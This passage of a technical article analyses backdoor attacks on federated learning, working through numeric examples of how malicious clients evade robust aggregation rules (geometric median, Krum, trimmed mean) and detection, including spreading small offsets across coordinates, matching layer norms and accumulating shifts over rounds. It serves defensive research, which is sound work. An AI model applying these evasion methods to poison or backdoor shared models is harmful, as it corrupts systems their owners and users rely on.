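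For small updates, truncation helps the server slightly. At D = 0.1R, three passes starting from the mean reach 0.097R, so the capture is almost complete.

### Where does RFA start?

All of these figures assume that the server starts from the plain mean. Pillutla and colleagues leave the starting point as an input to their algorithm, and their convergence proof requires only that it lie in the convex hull of the updates, meaning that it is some weighted average of them. The plain mean meets this condition and is a natural choice. pyRiemann, a software library from outside federated learning, starts its geometric median from the weighted mean by default.

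The remaining sensitivity to D comes entirely from the starting point, and other starting points also meet the condition. If the server in the example started from zero, meaning no change to the current model, the first pass would move the estimate to at most 0.25R, and three passes would bring it to 0.258R no matter how distant the malicious updates were.

A server that started from a random client's update would have a one in five chance of picking a malicious one. RFA treats any distance below one millionth as one millionth, so each of the two malicious updates would then get a weight of a million, and three passes would hardly move the estimate.

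The convergence guarantee of Pillutla and colleagues reflects this dependence. It bounds how much the weighted sum of distances at the current estimate exceeds the minimum. The main term of the bound grows with the square of the distance between the starting point and the true median, and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of passes. If the server starts from the mean, an attacker can make that distance arbitrarily large by sending a distant update. Convergence in the paper's experiments, as in the table above, was much faster than the bound guarantees.

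The RFA paper also tests extremely distant updates, in an attack called omniscient corruption. The corrupted clients choose their models so that the plain average becomes the negative of what it would have been. If these clients have a quarter of the weight and the honest models are all similar, each corrupted model must be about −7 times an honest one. Plain averaging diverged under this attack, while RFA converged with three passes, so the influence that corrupted models keep after three passes need not prevent convergence. The attack aimed to ruin the model, so the result provides little evidence about backdoors.

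Two of their other findings fit the calculation. When they varied the number of passes on a linear model for handwritten characters, fewer passes gave faster training for the same communication under low corruption, but more passes worked better under high corruption. A few runs with 10 or 50 clients per round also diverged when a quarter of the weight was corrupted. Chance probably explains some of these failures. If a quarter of all clients are corrupted and the server samples ten, about 8% of rounds will contain five or more corrupted clients, and even an exact median offers no protection in those rounds.

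Published implementations differ in how many passes they run. In ByzFL, a library of robust aggregation rules, *Geometric Median* runs three by default. OpenFL, a federated learning framework, allows up to four, and Blades' *fedlib.aggregators.GeoMed* allows up to 100. In the example, starting from the mean, about 0.001D of the initial shift caused by a very distant outlier would remain after four passes, and nothing measurable would remain after 100. Two experiments that report results for "the geometric median" may therefore have tested rules that respond differently to very large updates.

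The lower bound on distances, ν, also varies. ByzFL sets it to 0.1, which is 100,000 times the value used in RFA. Pillutla and colleagues point out that if ν is at least as large as the greatest distance between updates, the quantity being minimised is quadratic and its minimum is the plain mean. A server with ν = 0.1 would therefore take the plain mean in any round where all the updates were within 0.1 of each other. A large ν can also weaken capture. If R = 1 and D = 0.1 in the example, setting ν = 0.1 reduces the displacement from 0.1 to 0.07.

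### How much depends on the assumptions?

The example assumes that both malicious clients send identical updates. If their updates instead have the same length but are at right angles, their combined pull at large distances is √2 instead of 2, and the geometric median moves about 0.18R instead of 0.26R. By symmetry, the median always lies midway between their two directions, so it can no longer land on either update. Krum's cut-off falls to 1.13R, the same as for a single attacker, because the two malicious updates are no longer close to each other.

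Colluding attackers do not always send identical updates. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) studied a four-client system that predicts when engines will fail. When two clients colluded, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median failed completely, but Krum with f = 1 withstood the attack. With four clients and f = 1, Krum scores each update by its distance to its single nearest neighbour and selects the update with the lowest score. Two identical malicious updates would have scored zero, and Krum would have selected one of them, so the colluders presumably sent updates that differed from each other.

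Krum's cut-off depends heavily on the assumption that all honest updates are equally far from their mean. Suppose four are 0.5R from the mean and four are 1.5R from it, with each group evenly spread and at right angles to the other. The average distance is still R, but the closer group now has much lower scores, and the cut-off falls from 1.32R to 0.76R. Krum would therefore select an honest update over a malicious one at the average honest distance. To be selected, a malicious update has to score lower than the most central honest updates. The geometric median also moves less in this case, by about 0.20R, because honest updates near the centre resist small movements more strongly.

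The effect of a malicious update also depends on its direction. In the example, the honest updates do not vary at all in the malicious direction. If they instead varied only in that direction, with four at −R and four at +R along a single line, two malicious updates further out on the positive side would move the geometric median to +R, about four times as far as before. Real updates fall between these extremes, and an attacker whose backdoor resembles the ordinary disagreements between honest clients has an advantage that D alone does not capture.

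The honest mean is also zero in the example, so an update's norm equals its distance from that mean. When honest clients' updates share a direction, their mean is not zero, and an update can have an ordinary norm while lying far from every honest one.

The calculation covers a single round. If malicious clients appear in many rounds, even a displacement of 0.2R can accumulate, because no rule in the table keeps track of the updates it accepted in earlier rounds. Honest clients start each round from the shifted model, and their training may partly undo the shift, but it is unlikely to correct it if their data contain nothing that resembles the trigger.

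## Why is an ordinary total norm not enough?

The norm measures the length of an update but doesn't show which coordinates contribute to it. An update that changes a hundred parameters a lot can have the same norm as one that changes a million parameters slightly. Norm clipping treats the two alike, while the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median handle them very differently. An update of ordinary length can also stand out by its direction, its size in one part of the model, or its closeness to another client's update.

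### The trimmed mean in one coordinate

Ten clients again take part, two of them malicious. In one coordinate, the eight honest clients send

−1.4, −0.9, −0.5, −0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4,

which average to zero. Both malicious clients send the same value v, and the server drops the two highest and the two lowest of the ten values.

If v is 5, the server drops both 5s, along with −1.4 and −0.9. The average of the other six values is

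(−0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.4) / 6 = 0.383.

The result is the same for any v of 1.4 or more. The server trims the two highest values, which are both malicious, and the two lowest, which are the honest −0.9 and −1.4. The honest 0.9 and 1.4 stay in the average, so the result is still above zero.

| Malicious value v | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
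| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 20.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

When v is 0.5, the server drops only honest values, and each malicious value makes up a sixth of the average instead of a tenth. The trimmed mean moves further than the plain mean for any positive v below 1.92. Like the geometric median, it protects the server against large values but gives small ones more influence.

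### The same length in a hundred coordinates or a million

Now suppose the model has a million parameters. In every coordinate, the honest clients send the eight values above, randomly assigned to clients in each coordinate. The standard deviation s of these values, the square root of their average squared distance from the mean, is 0.87. Each honest update is then about s × √1,000,000 = 1,000s from the honest mean. This distance is the honest spread R, and because the honest mean is zero, it is also the update's ordinary norm.

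The two malicious clients send identical updates with this norm. They could concentrate the deviation in 100 coordinates, with a value of 100s in each and zero elsewhere, or spread it evenly, with a value of s in each of the million coordinates.

Under the trimmed mean, the concentrated deviation moves each of its 100 coordinates by 0.383, or 0.44s, for a total displacement of 0.44s × √100, or 4.4s. With the spread deviation, the malicious value in each coordinate is 0.87, just below the two highest honest values, so the server never drops it. Each of the 1,000,000 coordinates moves by s/3, for a total displacement of s/3 × √1,000,000, or 333s. The spread deviation therefore moves the trimmed mean about 75 times as far as the concentrated one, with an update of the same length.

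The geometric median moves by 0.258R in both cases, which is 258s.

| Rule | Deviation in 100 coordinates | Deviation in a million coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 200s | 200s |
| Norm clipping at 1,000s | 200s | 200s |
| Exact geometric median | 258s | 258s |
| Krum | 1,000s | 1,000s |
| Trimmed mean | 4.4s | 333s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4s | 400s |

The first four rules depend at most on lengths and distances. These stay the same when the coordinate axes are rotated, whereas a concentrated deviation differs from a spread one only in how it lines up with the axes. That alignment strongly affects the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, because they sort the values along each axis separately. Zhao and colleagues list the geometric median with the trimmed mean among the rules that work along single axes, but the geometric median depends only on distances, so rotating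 the axes does not affect it.

Whether the trimmed mean or the geometric median protects better depends on how the attacker's deviation is spread across coordinates. The trimmed mean is far more protective when the deviation is confined to a few coordinates, and making that deviation longer doesn't help the attacker. But an evenly spread deviation moves the trimmed mean further than it moves the geometric median or the plain mean. An attacker therefore has a reason to spread the change when facing a trimmed mean, but gains nothing by doing so against a geometric median.

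### What the coordinates reveal

A server that reads individual updates can compare their coordinates in two ways. It can look at one coordinate across all the clients, as trimming does, and ask whether a client's value is far from the mean relative to the variance (the square of the standard deviation). It can also look at all the coordinates of a single update. Here are some statistics of the second kind for the updates in the example:

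| Statistic | Honest update | Concentrated | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1,000s | 1,000s | 1,000s |
| Mean of its coordinates | About 0 | 0.01s | s |
| Standard deviation of its coordinates | s | s | 0 |
| Largest coordinate | 1.6s | 100s | s |
| Share of squared length in its 100 largest coordinates | 0.03% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Share of positive coordinates | 50% | 0.01% | 100% |

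The norm is the same in all three columns, but the other rows are enough to tell the updates apart. The concentrated update also has an ordinary standard deviation, and only its extreme values reveal it. The evenly spread update has no extreme values, so trimming keeps it, but it consists of a million identical numbers, which no honest client would send.

Real malicious updates are less obvious, because a malicious client usually trains on ordinary data as well, so its update contains ordinary variation. It is hard to tell from the norm what else the update contains. If a client takes an honest update of norm 1,000s and adds a deviation of 458s at right angles to it, the new norm is √(1,000² + 458²)s, or about 1,100s. The deviation is almost half as long as the honest update but raises the norm by only 10%. If the deviation added the same amount to every coordinate, the mean of the coordinates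 would rise to about 0.46s, whereas the mean in an honest update would typically be within a few thousandths of s of zero.

### How small offsets add up to a large distance

If an update differs from the honest mean by the same amount in each of d coordinates, its distance from the mean is that amount times √d, so the distance grows with the number of parameters. An offset of 0.1s per coordinate produces a distance of s in a model with 100 parameters, 100s in a model with a million, and 1,000s in a model with 100 million.

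If an honest update differs from the mean by s in every coordinate, its total distance from the mean is s√d, and a rule based on distance has to tolerate that much or it would reject honest clients. In the million-parameter example, an attacker could move a single parameter by 1,000s, leave the rest at the mean, and still be no further from the mean than an honest client.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) used this argument against Krum and similar rules, since many small disagreements can add up to the same total distance as one very large one. The leeway this gives an attacker grows at least as fast as √d. The paper's remedy, *Bulyan*, applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then takes a form of trimmed mean over that set. The trimming removes the single extreme value that the selection may have let through.

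Trimming is much less effective against an attacker who shifts every coordinate by an ordinary amount. No single value looks unusual, but together the shifts can move an update as far from the mean as an honest one, all in a direction the attacker chose. Combining the two rules doesn't stop this, because the update is ordinary by both measures. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) lists high dimension as a limitation of the standard framework for Byzantine-robust learning.

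### "A Little Is Enough"

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* noted in 2018 that moderate malicious values are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg based an attack on this idea in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). They observed that earlier attacks and defences all assumed an attacker must change at least some parameters by a large amount. Their attack instead makes small changes to many parameters, keeping each parameter within the normal variation of honest values.

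The attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates. The malicious clients first train honestly, then use the mean and standard deviation of their own results to estimate everyone else's. The further a malicious value is from the mean, the fewer honest values lie beyond it. As long as enough honest values do, the malicious values can occupy the middle of the sorted list, where a rule that keeps values near the median will keep them too. To plant a backdoor, the attacker looks for a model that responds to the trigger and whose values are close enough to the mean to be kept.

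To test how much damage such small offsets could do, Baruch and colleagues first shifted every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation, with no defence in place. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the difficulty of the task. Workers disagree more on a harder task, so the standard deviation is larger and an attacker can shift the parameters further.

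They then tested the attack with 51 workers, some of them malicious. In one untargeted experiment on CIFAR-10, 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. This is very close to the spread deviation in the example above, where two of ten clients do the same. The calculation predicts that the plain mean moves least, the trimmed mean further and Krum furthest, and the damage followed that order. Accuracy fell by 28% of its original value under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. (Their trimmed mean keeps a fixed number of values nearest the median, which differs slightly from dropping the same number at each end.)

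Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean alone because its first stage discards mostly honest updates. In a similar experiment on MNIST, 24% of the workers were malicious, but their updates could make up to 48% of those that reached the second stage.

In the backdoor experiments, the trigger was a bright square in the corner of the image, and 24% of the workers were malicious. The attacker used a smaller range than in the untargeted experiments, to avoid harming accuracy on clean images.

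| Rule | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 59.1% | 7.3% | 36.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% | 99.9% |

Without an attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.6%. The backdoor worked under all three robust rules, but under plain averaging it failed on CIFAR-10 and was weaker on MNIST. This is because a small malicious value has the least effect under the plain mean, as in the single-coordinate example. Plain averaging still isn't safe. When Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes on MNIST, the backdoor worked on every triggered image with this rule, and clean accuracy was still 95.6%.

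They did not test the geometric median. In the example, an evenly spread deviation with D = R moves it by 258s, which is between the shifts of the plain mean and the trimmed mean. With smaller offsets, it does worse than both. If the two malicious clients shift every coordinate by 0.1s, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median both move all the way to the malicious update, a distance of 100s, while the trimmed mean moves by 33s and the plain mean by 20s.

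In these experiments, every worker trained on a portion of the same data, so a few malicious workers could estimate the honest range accurately. Clients in federated learning have different data, which widens the honest range but makes it harder to estimate from a few clients. The attacker also took part in every round. Zhao and colleagues say that the attack has no significant effect when a server samples a few clients from a large population, especially on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images. They attribute this mainly to the server selecting malicious clients less often. However, they studied untargeted attacks, and a backdoor might need less frequent participation.

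### Direction and signs

An attacker who makes only small changes can look more typical than some honest clients. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved this for the untargeted version of the attack in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*. If all clients draw on the same kind of data and the attacker's change is small enough, the malicious update can be closer to the true mean than some honest updates, and its cosine similarity with that mean can be higher.

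Suppose instead that the honest updates in the example have a shared part of length 300s, which is now their mean. Each update also has its own variation of length 1,000s at right angles to the mean. The malicious clients send the mean plus an offset of 0.5s per coordinate, also at right angles to the mean.

| | Distance from the honest mean | Cosine with the honest mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
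| Honest update | 1,000s | 0.29 | 1,044s |
| Malicious update | 500s | 0.51 | 583s |

The malicious update is closer to the center of the updates than any honest one, in both distance and direction, because it lacks the individual variation that honest training produces. Its norm is conspicuously small for the same reason. A server that checked only for norms that are too large would miss this.

Cosines are also unreliable because honest updates differ so much in direction. *MARS* (2025) reports a cosine of around −0.08 between backdoor updates and honest ones, but −0.54 between the updates of two honest clients. A server that rejected updates for pointing away from the rest would therefore have removed honest clients before the attackers. The backdoor updates in that paper could also have smaller norms than the honest ones.

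Xu and colleagues found that the signs of the coordinates were more revealing. In most coordinates the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so even a small shift can turn a positive value negative. For instance, if the mean is 0.3 standard deviations, shifting it down by 0.5 standard deviations makes it −0.2 standard deviations. Shifting every coordinate flips enough signs to change the share of positive values noticeably. Xu and colleagues trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without an attack, calculated what the malicious update would have been, and found that its shares of positive and negative values differed from those of honest updates.

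This evidence applies best to the untargeted attack, which moves every coordinate by the same number of standard deviations. A backdoor update moves coordinates by different amounts, some up and some down, so its mix of positive and negative signs may be much closer to that of an honest update.

### Closeness between colluding clients

Two updates can each look ordinary alone but suspicious together. In the ten-client example, the two malicious updates have the same norm as the honest ones but are identical to each other, while the honest updates are all far apart. Detecting this requires comparing updates with each other, not just measuring each one separately.

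Defences differ in whether they treat closeness between updates as a sign of honesty or of an attack. Krum treats it as a sign of honesty, which is why identical updates helped the attackers in the earlier calculation. *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (2026) treats it as a sign of an attack, at least when clients have different data, because honest updates may then vary widely while malicious ones tend to cluster more tightly. *FedSurrogate* (2026) argues that malicious updates are not highly correlated when clients' data differ, and criticises an earlier defence for assuming that they are.

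Both can be right, because how close the malicious updates are to each other depends on how the attackers produce them. Copies of one update are easy to spot, but the updates will differ more if each client trains a backdoor on its own data. *MARS* describes an existing attack that adds a different noise pattern to each malicious update, which makes the updates less alike without weakening the backdoor. The statistic also requires at least two malicious clients in the same round, and random sampling often selects fewer.

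### The norms of single layers

The total norm of an update combines the changes to every layer of the network, so it can hide a large change in one layer. Suppose an honest update has norm 10 and the part of it for one layer has norm 1. That layer accounts for 1% of the squared norm. If a malicious client doubles the change in this layer and leaves the others alone, the layer's norm rises by 100%, but the total norm rises by only about 1.5%, to √(100 − 1 + 4) ≈ 10.15.

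In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment* (2025), Yang, Yan and colleagues measured the norm of each layer in honest and malicious updates to VGG19, an image classifier, every 50 rounds. The norms varied considerably between layers for both kinds of update, and the ratio of malicious to honest norms also varied. A malicious update could be much larger than an honest one in one layer and about the same size in another.

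A client that scales its whole update to the honest norm therefore usually doesn't match the honest norm in each layer. In the example, the malicious client would have to halve its update to bring the enlarged layer back to norm 1. The total norm would then be about 5, half the ordinary value, and most of the other layers would be too small.

*Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* reports that malicious updates that look inconspicuous as a whole are often anomalous in particular layers, and *FedSurrogate* relies on backdoor signals being concentrated in a few layers. This suggests that a real backdoor update is less concentrated than one confined to 100 coordinates but more concentrated than one spread evenly over a million, and that the trimmed mean's response to it lies between its responses to those two cases.

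Checking each layer separately also gives honest clients more chances to look unusual. If a server flagged the most extreme 5% of updates in each of 19 layers, and the layers varied independently, it would have a 62% chance of flagging an honest update at least once. Layers are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a client with unusual data may well deviate in several layers at once.

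## Why do robustness proofs not rule out backdoors?

Some aggregation rules come with a proof that malicious clients can move the result only a limited distance, whatever they send. The limit is a multiple of the spread of the honest updates. It holds even for attacks that keep each coordinate within its normal variation, but a model can stay within the limit and still contain a backdoor.

### RFA's bound

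Suppose malicious clients hold a share t of the total weight, with t below one half. Choose any reference point, such as the honest mean, and let R be the distance from it to the farthest honest update. Pillutla and colleagues rely on a classical result, which puts the exact geometric median within

2(1 − t) / (1 − 2t) × R

of the reference point. With two malicious clients out of ten, t is 0.2 and the factor is about 2.67. It is 6 at t = 0.4 and grows without limit as t approaches one half.

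The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let Δ be the distance from the reference point to the median. An honest update is at most R from the reference point, so it is at least Δ − R from the median. Moving from the reference point to the median therefore adds at least Δ − 2R to each honest distance, while it shortens each malicious distance by at most Δ. Since the median has the smallest total distance, the increase can't exceed the reduction:

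(1 − t)(Δ − 2R) ≤ tΔ.

Solving for Δ gives the bound. The bound does not depend on the length of the malicious updates, because moving the result by a distance Δ brings it at most Δ closer to any update, however far away.

If the server stops Weiszfeld's algorithm early, the bound increases by ε/(1 − 2t), where ε is the amount by which the weighted average distance exceeds its minimum. In the earlier ten-client example, malicious updates at 1,000R left the estimate at 3.9R after three passes. At that point ε is about 1.7R, which raises the bound from 2.67R to 5.4R.

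The bound is loose. The exact median moved only 0.258R in that example, and a proof that balances the pulls on the median instead of adding up distances gives a bound of about 1.03R for any arrangement. But no proof could bring the bound below R, because two attackers can move the median that far when the honest updates vary only along the attackers' line.

### Distance and behaviour

A simple classifier might multiply each feature of a picture by a weight, add the results, and answer "bird" if the total is positive. One feature measures a pixel pattern that never occurs in honest data, so its value is 0 for every honest picture. The attacker's trigger sets it to 10. Without the trigger, a picture of a car scores −2. If the pattern's weight rises from 0 to 0.21, the same picture with the trigger scores 0.1, and the classifier calls it a bird. The scores of all honest pictures stay the same.

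If R is 1, two malicious clients out of ten can cause a shift larger than this 0.21 in one round under the geometric median. The bound limits only the length of the shift, so it applies equally to this direction and to one in which the same shift would be harmless.

Proofs that cover all of training have a similar gap, because they measure success on ordinary data. Pillutla and colleagues convert their distance bound into a bound on the average loss over the clients' data. *Fixing by Mixing* requires the final model to have a nearly zero gradient on the honest clients' average loss, so small changes to the model would barely improve it on their data. The backdoored classifier has the same loss and gradient on the honest clients' data as the clean one, so it meets both standards as well as the clean one does.

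RFA's convergence theorem also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the loss is strongly convex. Under strong convexity, moving away from the best model in any direction raises the honest loss. In the classifier example, changing the pattern's weight doesn't change the honest loss, so the theorem doesn't apply.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) studies generalisation (performance on new data of the same kind) rather than training loss. It concludes that clients who send arbitrary updates harm generalisation more than clients who only poison their data. But a model that generalises well can still have a backdoor, because such data need not contain the trigger.

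Some defences do have guarantees specifically against backdoors. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a weighted geometric median with clipping and random noise. Its guarantee holds as long as the attack's magnitude stays within a certified radius. RFA's bound covers updates of any size but gives a weaker guarantee.

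### Edge-case backdoors

How far does a model have to move to acquire a backdoor? Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, answered this by way of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Suppose alterations of size at most ε would make the model give the attacker's output on a chosen set of inputs. Under certain conditions, the attacker can get the same outputs on the *unaltered* inputs by changing the weights of one layer by at most

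ε × √(number of chosen inputs) / ρ,

without affecting the outputs on ordinary data. Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations. It is close to zero when some inputs produce activations that are nearly a combination of those from other inputs.

The theorem also gives a lower bound, which is higher when the chosen inputs more closely resemble ordinary ones inside the network. In the classifier, for example, if the trigger raised the pattern feature only to 1, the weight would have to rise by more than 2 instead of 0.2.

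One demanding condition is that the activations from all the inputs must be linearly independent. The layer therefore needs at least as many units as there are inputs, which means over 50,000 units for the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists nearby, not that an attacker can steer federated training to it.

Wang and colleagues concluded that an attacker should choose *edge cases*, inputs that could plausibly occur but are very rare in the training and test data. They taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a digit classifier to read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. Honest clients have little or no data that would correct such mistakes.

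Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of the unusual examples, correctly labelled. The attack weakened as the honest clients' share of these examples grew, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. The researchers believe that honest training on these examples "erases" the backdoor.

A robust rule can block this correction. In another experiment, ten honest clients and the attacker all held Southwest photographs. Krum never selected an update from any of them, so it excluded the attacker's updates but also discarded the honest updates that contained information about those planes. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted such updates, but only when several of those honest clients appeared in the same round.

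### Heterogeneity and the limits of any rule

If all honest updates were identical, R would be zero and the exact geometric median would return the honest update, so an attacker could not insert a backdoor. The bound leaves room for one only because honest clients differ.

RFA's bound depends on the farthest honest update, so a single unusual client can weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose seven honest updates are at distance 1 from their mean and an eighth is at distance 5. With two malicious clients, the bound is 2.67 × 5, or 13.3. *Fixing by Mixing* uses the average squared distance instead:

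(distance of the result from the honest mean)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest updates from their mean).

Here κ depends on the rule and the share of malicious clients. The average squared distance in the example is (7 × 1 + 25)/8 = 4. Its square root is 2, so the bound for the geometric median falls to 2.67 × 2, or about 5.3.

The table gives √κ, the largest displacement the proofs allow, in multiples of this root-mean-square spread. The proofs cover a slightly modified version of Krum.

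| Rule | 2 malicious clients of 10 | 1 malicious client of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.63 | 0.25 |
| Geometric median | 2.67 | 2.02 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.67 | 2.02 |
| Krum | 2.83 | 2.46 |
| Plain mean | No limit | No limit |

The lower limit exists because a server cannot always tell malicious clients from unusual honest ones. Suppose eight clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two sending 1 are malicious, all honest clients agree on 0, so a robust rule has to return 0. If the two malicious clients are instead among those sending 0, the honest updates are six 0s and two 1s, with a mean of 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 again, and its error is 0.58 times the standard deviation of the honest updates.

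The guarantee for the trimmed mean improves steadily as attackers become rarer, but the guarantees for the geometric median and Krum do not. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, 50 honest clients send +1, and one malicious client sends +1. The honest mean is 0. The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum all return +1, because the malicious client puts +1 in the majority. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end returns about 0.01.

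This ranking doesn't predict which rule is safest against a backdoor. The backdoor that Baruch and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 succeeded under the trimmed mean, which has the best guarantee in the table, and failed under the plain mean, which has none. The proofs cover the worst case over all possible updates, but that attack used only small offsets.

*Fixing by Mixing* improves the weaker guarantees by first replacing each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours. With one malicious client in 100, this lowers the geometric median's limit from 2.02 to 0.64. But with two in ten, the general formula gives 4.0, worse than the 2.67 without mixing.

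Mixing helped more in experiments than this suggests. With four malicious workers out of 17 and very uneven MNIST data, mixing raised the lowest accuracy across five attacks from 58% to 75% for the geometric median and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether mixing would stop a backdoor.

### Small shifts over many rounds

A limit on how far the model can shift in each round does not by itself limit how far it can shift over many rounds. Suppose a backdoor requires a shift of 2R, and two malicious clients out of ten move the geometric median by 0.258R in the same direction each round. If honest training undoes none of this, they reach 2R in eight rounds.

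If honest training undoes 10% of the accumulated shift each round, the attackers need 15 rounds to create the backdoor. The shift can never exceed 2.58R, because at that size honest training removes as much each round as the attackers add. If the attackers appear only every tenth round, the shift peaks at about 0.40R and the backdoor never forms. If honest training undid none of the shift, attackers who appear every tenth round would succeed after about 70 rounds.

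Whether honest training counteracts the backdoor therefore matters more than how often the attackers take part. Wang and colleagues found that when edge-case attackers took part less often, they planted the backdoor more slowly but still succeeded if training lasted long enough. We would expect this if honest data hardly constrain the backdoor's direction.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that, on some training problems, any rule that ignores earlier rounds keeps a non-zero error, even after infinitely many rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for data that an adversary can change from round to round. For rules with bounded error, the guarantee on total excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average excess loss per round need not shrink.

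A server could look through past updates for a client whose updates always lean in the same direction. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* assumes that the malicious participants stay the same, and suggests registering participants in advance to stop them from changing identity. Registration wouldn't help much in the largest setting of Dao and colleagues, where the server samples 50 of about 660,000 clients each round. A client takes part on average once every 13,200 rounds, so the server has almost no history to examine.

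### "Hammer and Anvil"

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a theory based on the distance δ between the average honest update and the average malicious one. They argue that robust aggregation and outlier detection (the "anvil") work best when δ is large, while removal defences (the "hammer") work best when it is small. One removal defence, fine-tuning the combined model on a little clean data, can erase a weak backdoor but would have to damage the model to erase a strong one.

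In this theory, the anvil stops every backdoor with δ above some threshold δ₁, and the hammer removes every backdoor with δ below some threshold δ₂. An attacker facing both needs a backdoor with δ between δ₂ and δ₁. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that for a suitable pair of defences δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁, which would leave no gap between the thresholds.

These claims rest on informal arguments and experiments rather than proofs, and the first threshold doesn't exist for every rule. Clipping and the geometric median limit the effect of a distant update but don't remove it. The experiments included a similar rule, *median-of-means*, which averages clients in random groups and takes the coordinate-wise median of the averages. Two malicious clients out of 20 defeated it by sending extremely *large* updates, which δ₁ should have ruled out. The theory fits rules that reject updates, such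 as Krum, better than rules that only limit their influence. The theory also describes an attack by its distance alone, so it can't distinguish a shift along the trigger's weight from an equally long shift that does nothing.

### What a limit on distance still achieves

Defenders can reply that a limit is useful even if it doesn't make backdoors impossible. Under plain averaging, the two attackers in the accumulation example could reach 2R in one round by sending updates of length 10R. With the geometric median, they must take part in at least eight rounds. If honest training undoes 10% of the shift per round, a single attacker among the ten clients can't get beyond about 1.1R, so the attack requires a second malicious client. A longer attack also gives the server more chances to notice it.

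The experiments of Fenaux and colleagues only partly support this reply. They used CIFAR-10, 20 clients, and an attacker who saw every honest update and knew the defence's settings. One malicious client was enough to defeat clipping or Krum, the same number as with no defence. Defeating median-of-means took two, and defeating the most resistant single defence, a detector called Multi-Metrics, took four. The experiments did not include the geometric median.

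Combining defences made the attack harder still. When the server also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean images, the attacker needed four malicious clients instead of one to defeat clipping. Krum with fine-tuning held even against eight, but only in the sense that the attack success rate (ASR) was 27%, below the 50% threshold for a successful defence. Fine-tuning did not help median-of-means, which two malicious clients still defeated.

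## How do attackers keep a backdoor update close to honest ones, and what does it cost them?

The change that plants a backdoor also makes the update unusual, so an attacker usually has to give something up to look honest. Published attacks use four main methods: penalizing unusual updates during training, limiting the update's length, choosing a backdoor that needs little change to the model, and dividing the change among several clients.

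### Backdoor strength under a stealth limit

Write u for the malicious update, s(u) for the statistic the server measures, and τ for the largest value it accepts. The attacker's problem is to

minimise the backdoor loss of u, subject to s(u) ≤ τ.

The *backdoor loss* measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs. Most attacks add the loss on ordinary inputs to keep clean accuracy high. Every update that passes a tight limit also passes a looser one, so tightening the limit either raises the lowest loss the attacker can reach or leaves it unchanged.

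Suppose a backdoor needs an update of length 2 in one direction, and an update of length x in that direction has a backdoor loss of (2 − x)². The attacker goes as far as the limit allows:

| Limit on length | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest backdoor loss | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

Each further tightening costs more than the last. A mild limit therefore barely weakens the backdoor, while a strict one can prevent it.

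The aggregation rule also affects the cost. If k of m clients are malicious and a server clips updates to norm M before averaging them equally, they can move the result by at most kM/m in one round. To achieve a displacement b in that round, they need

kM/m ≥ b.

An attacker can choose a backdoor with a smaller b or control more clients, and the server can lower M. If the server combines updates with the exact geometric median, M hardly matters, because shortening a distant update doesn't reduce its influence on the median.

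### Constrain-and-scale

Bagdasaryan and colleagues built the penalty into the attacker's training and called the method *constrain-and-scale*. The attacker minimises

α × (loss on ordinary and triggered inputs) + (1 − α) × (measure of how unusual the model looks),

then scales the resulting update as in model replacement. They assume the attacker knows which measure the server uses.

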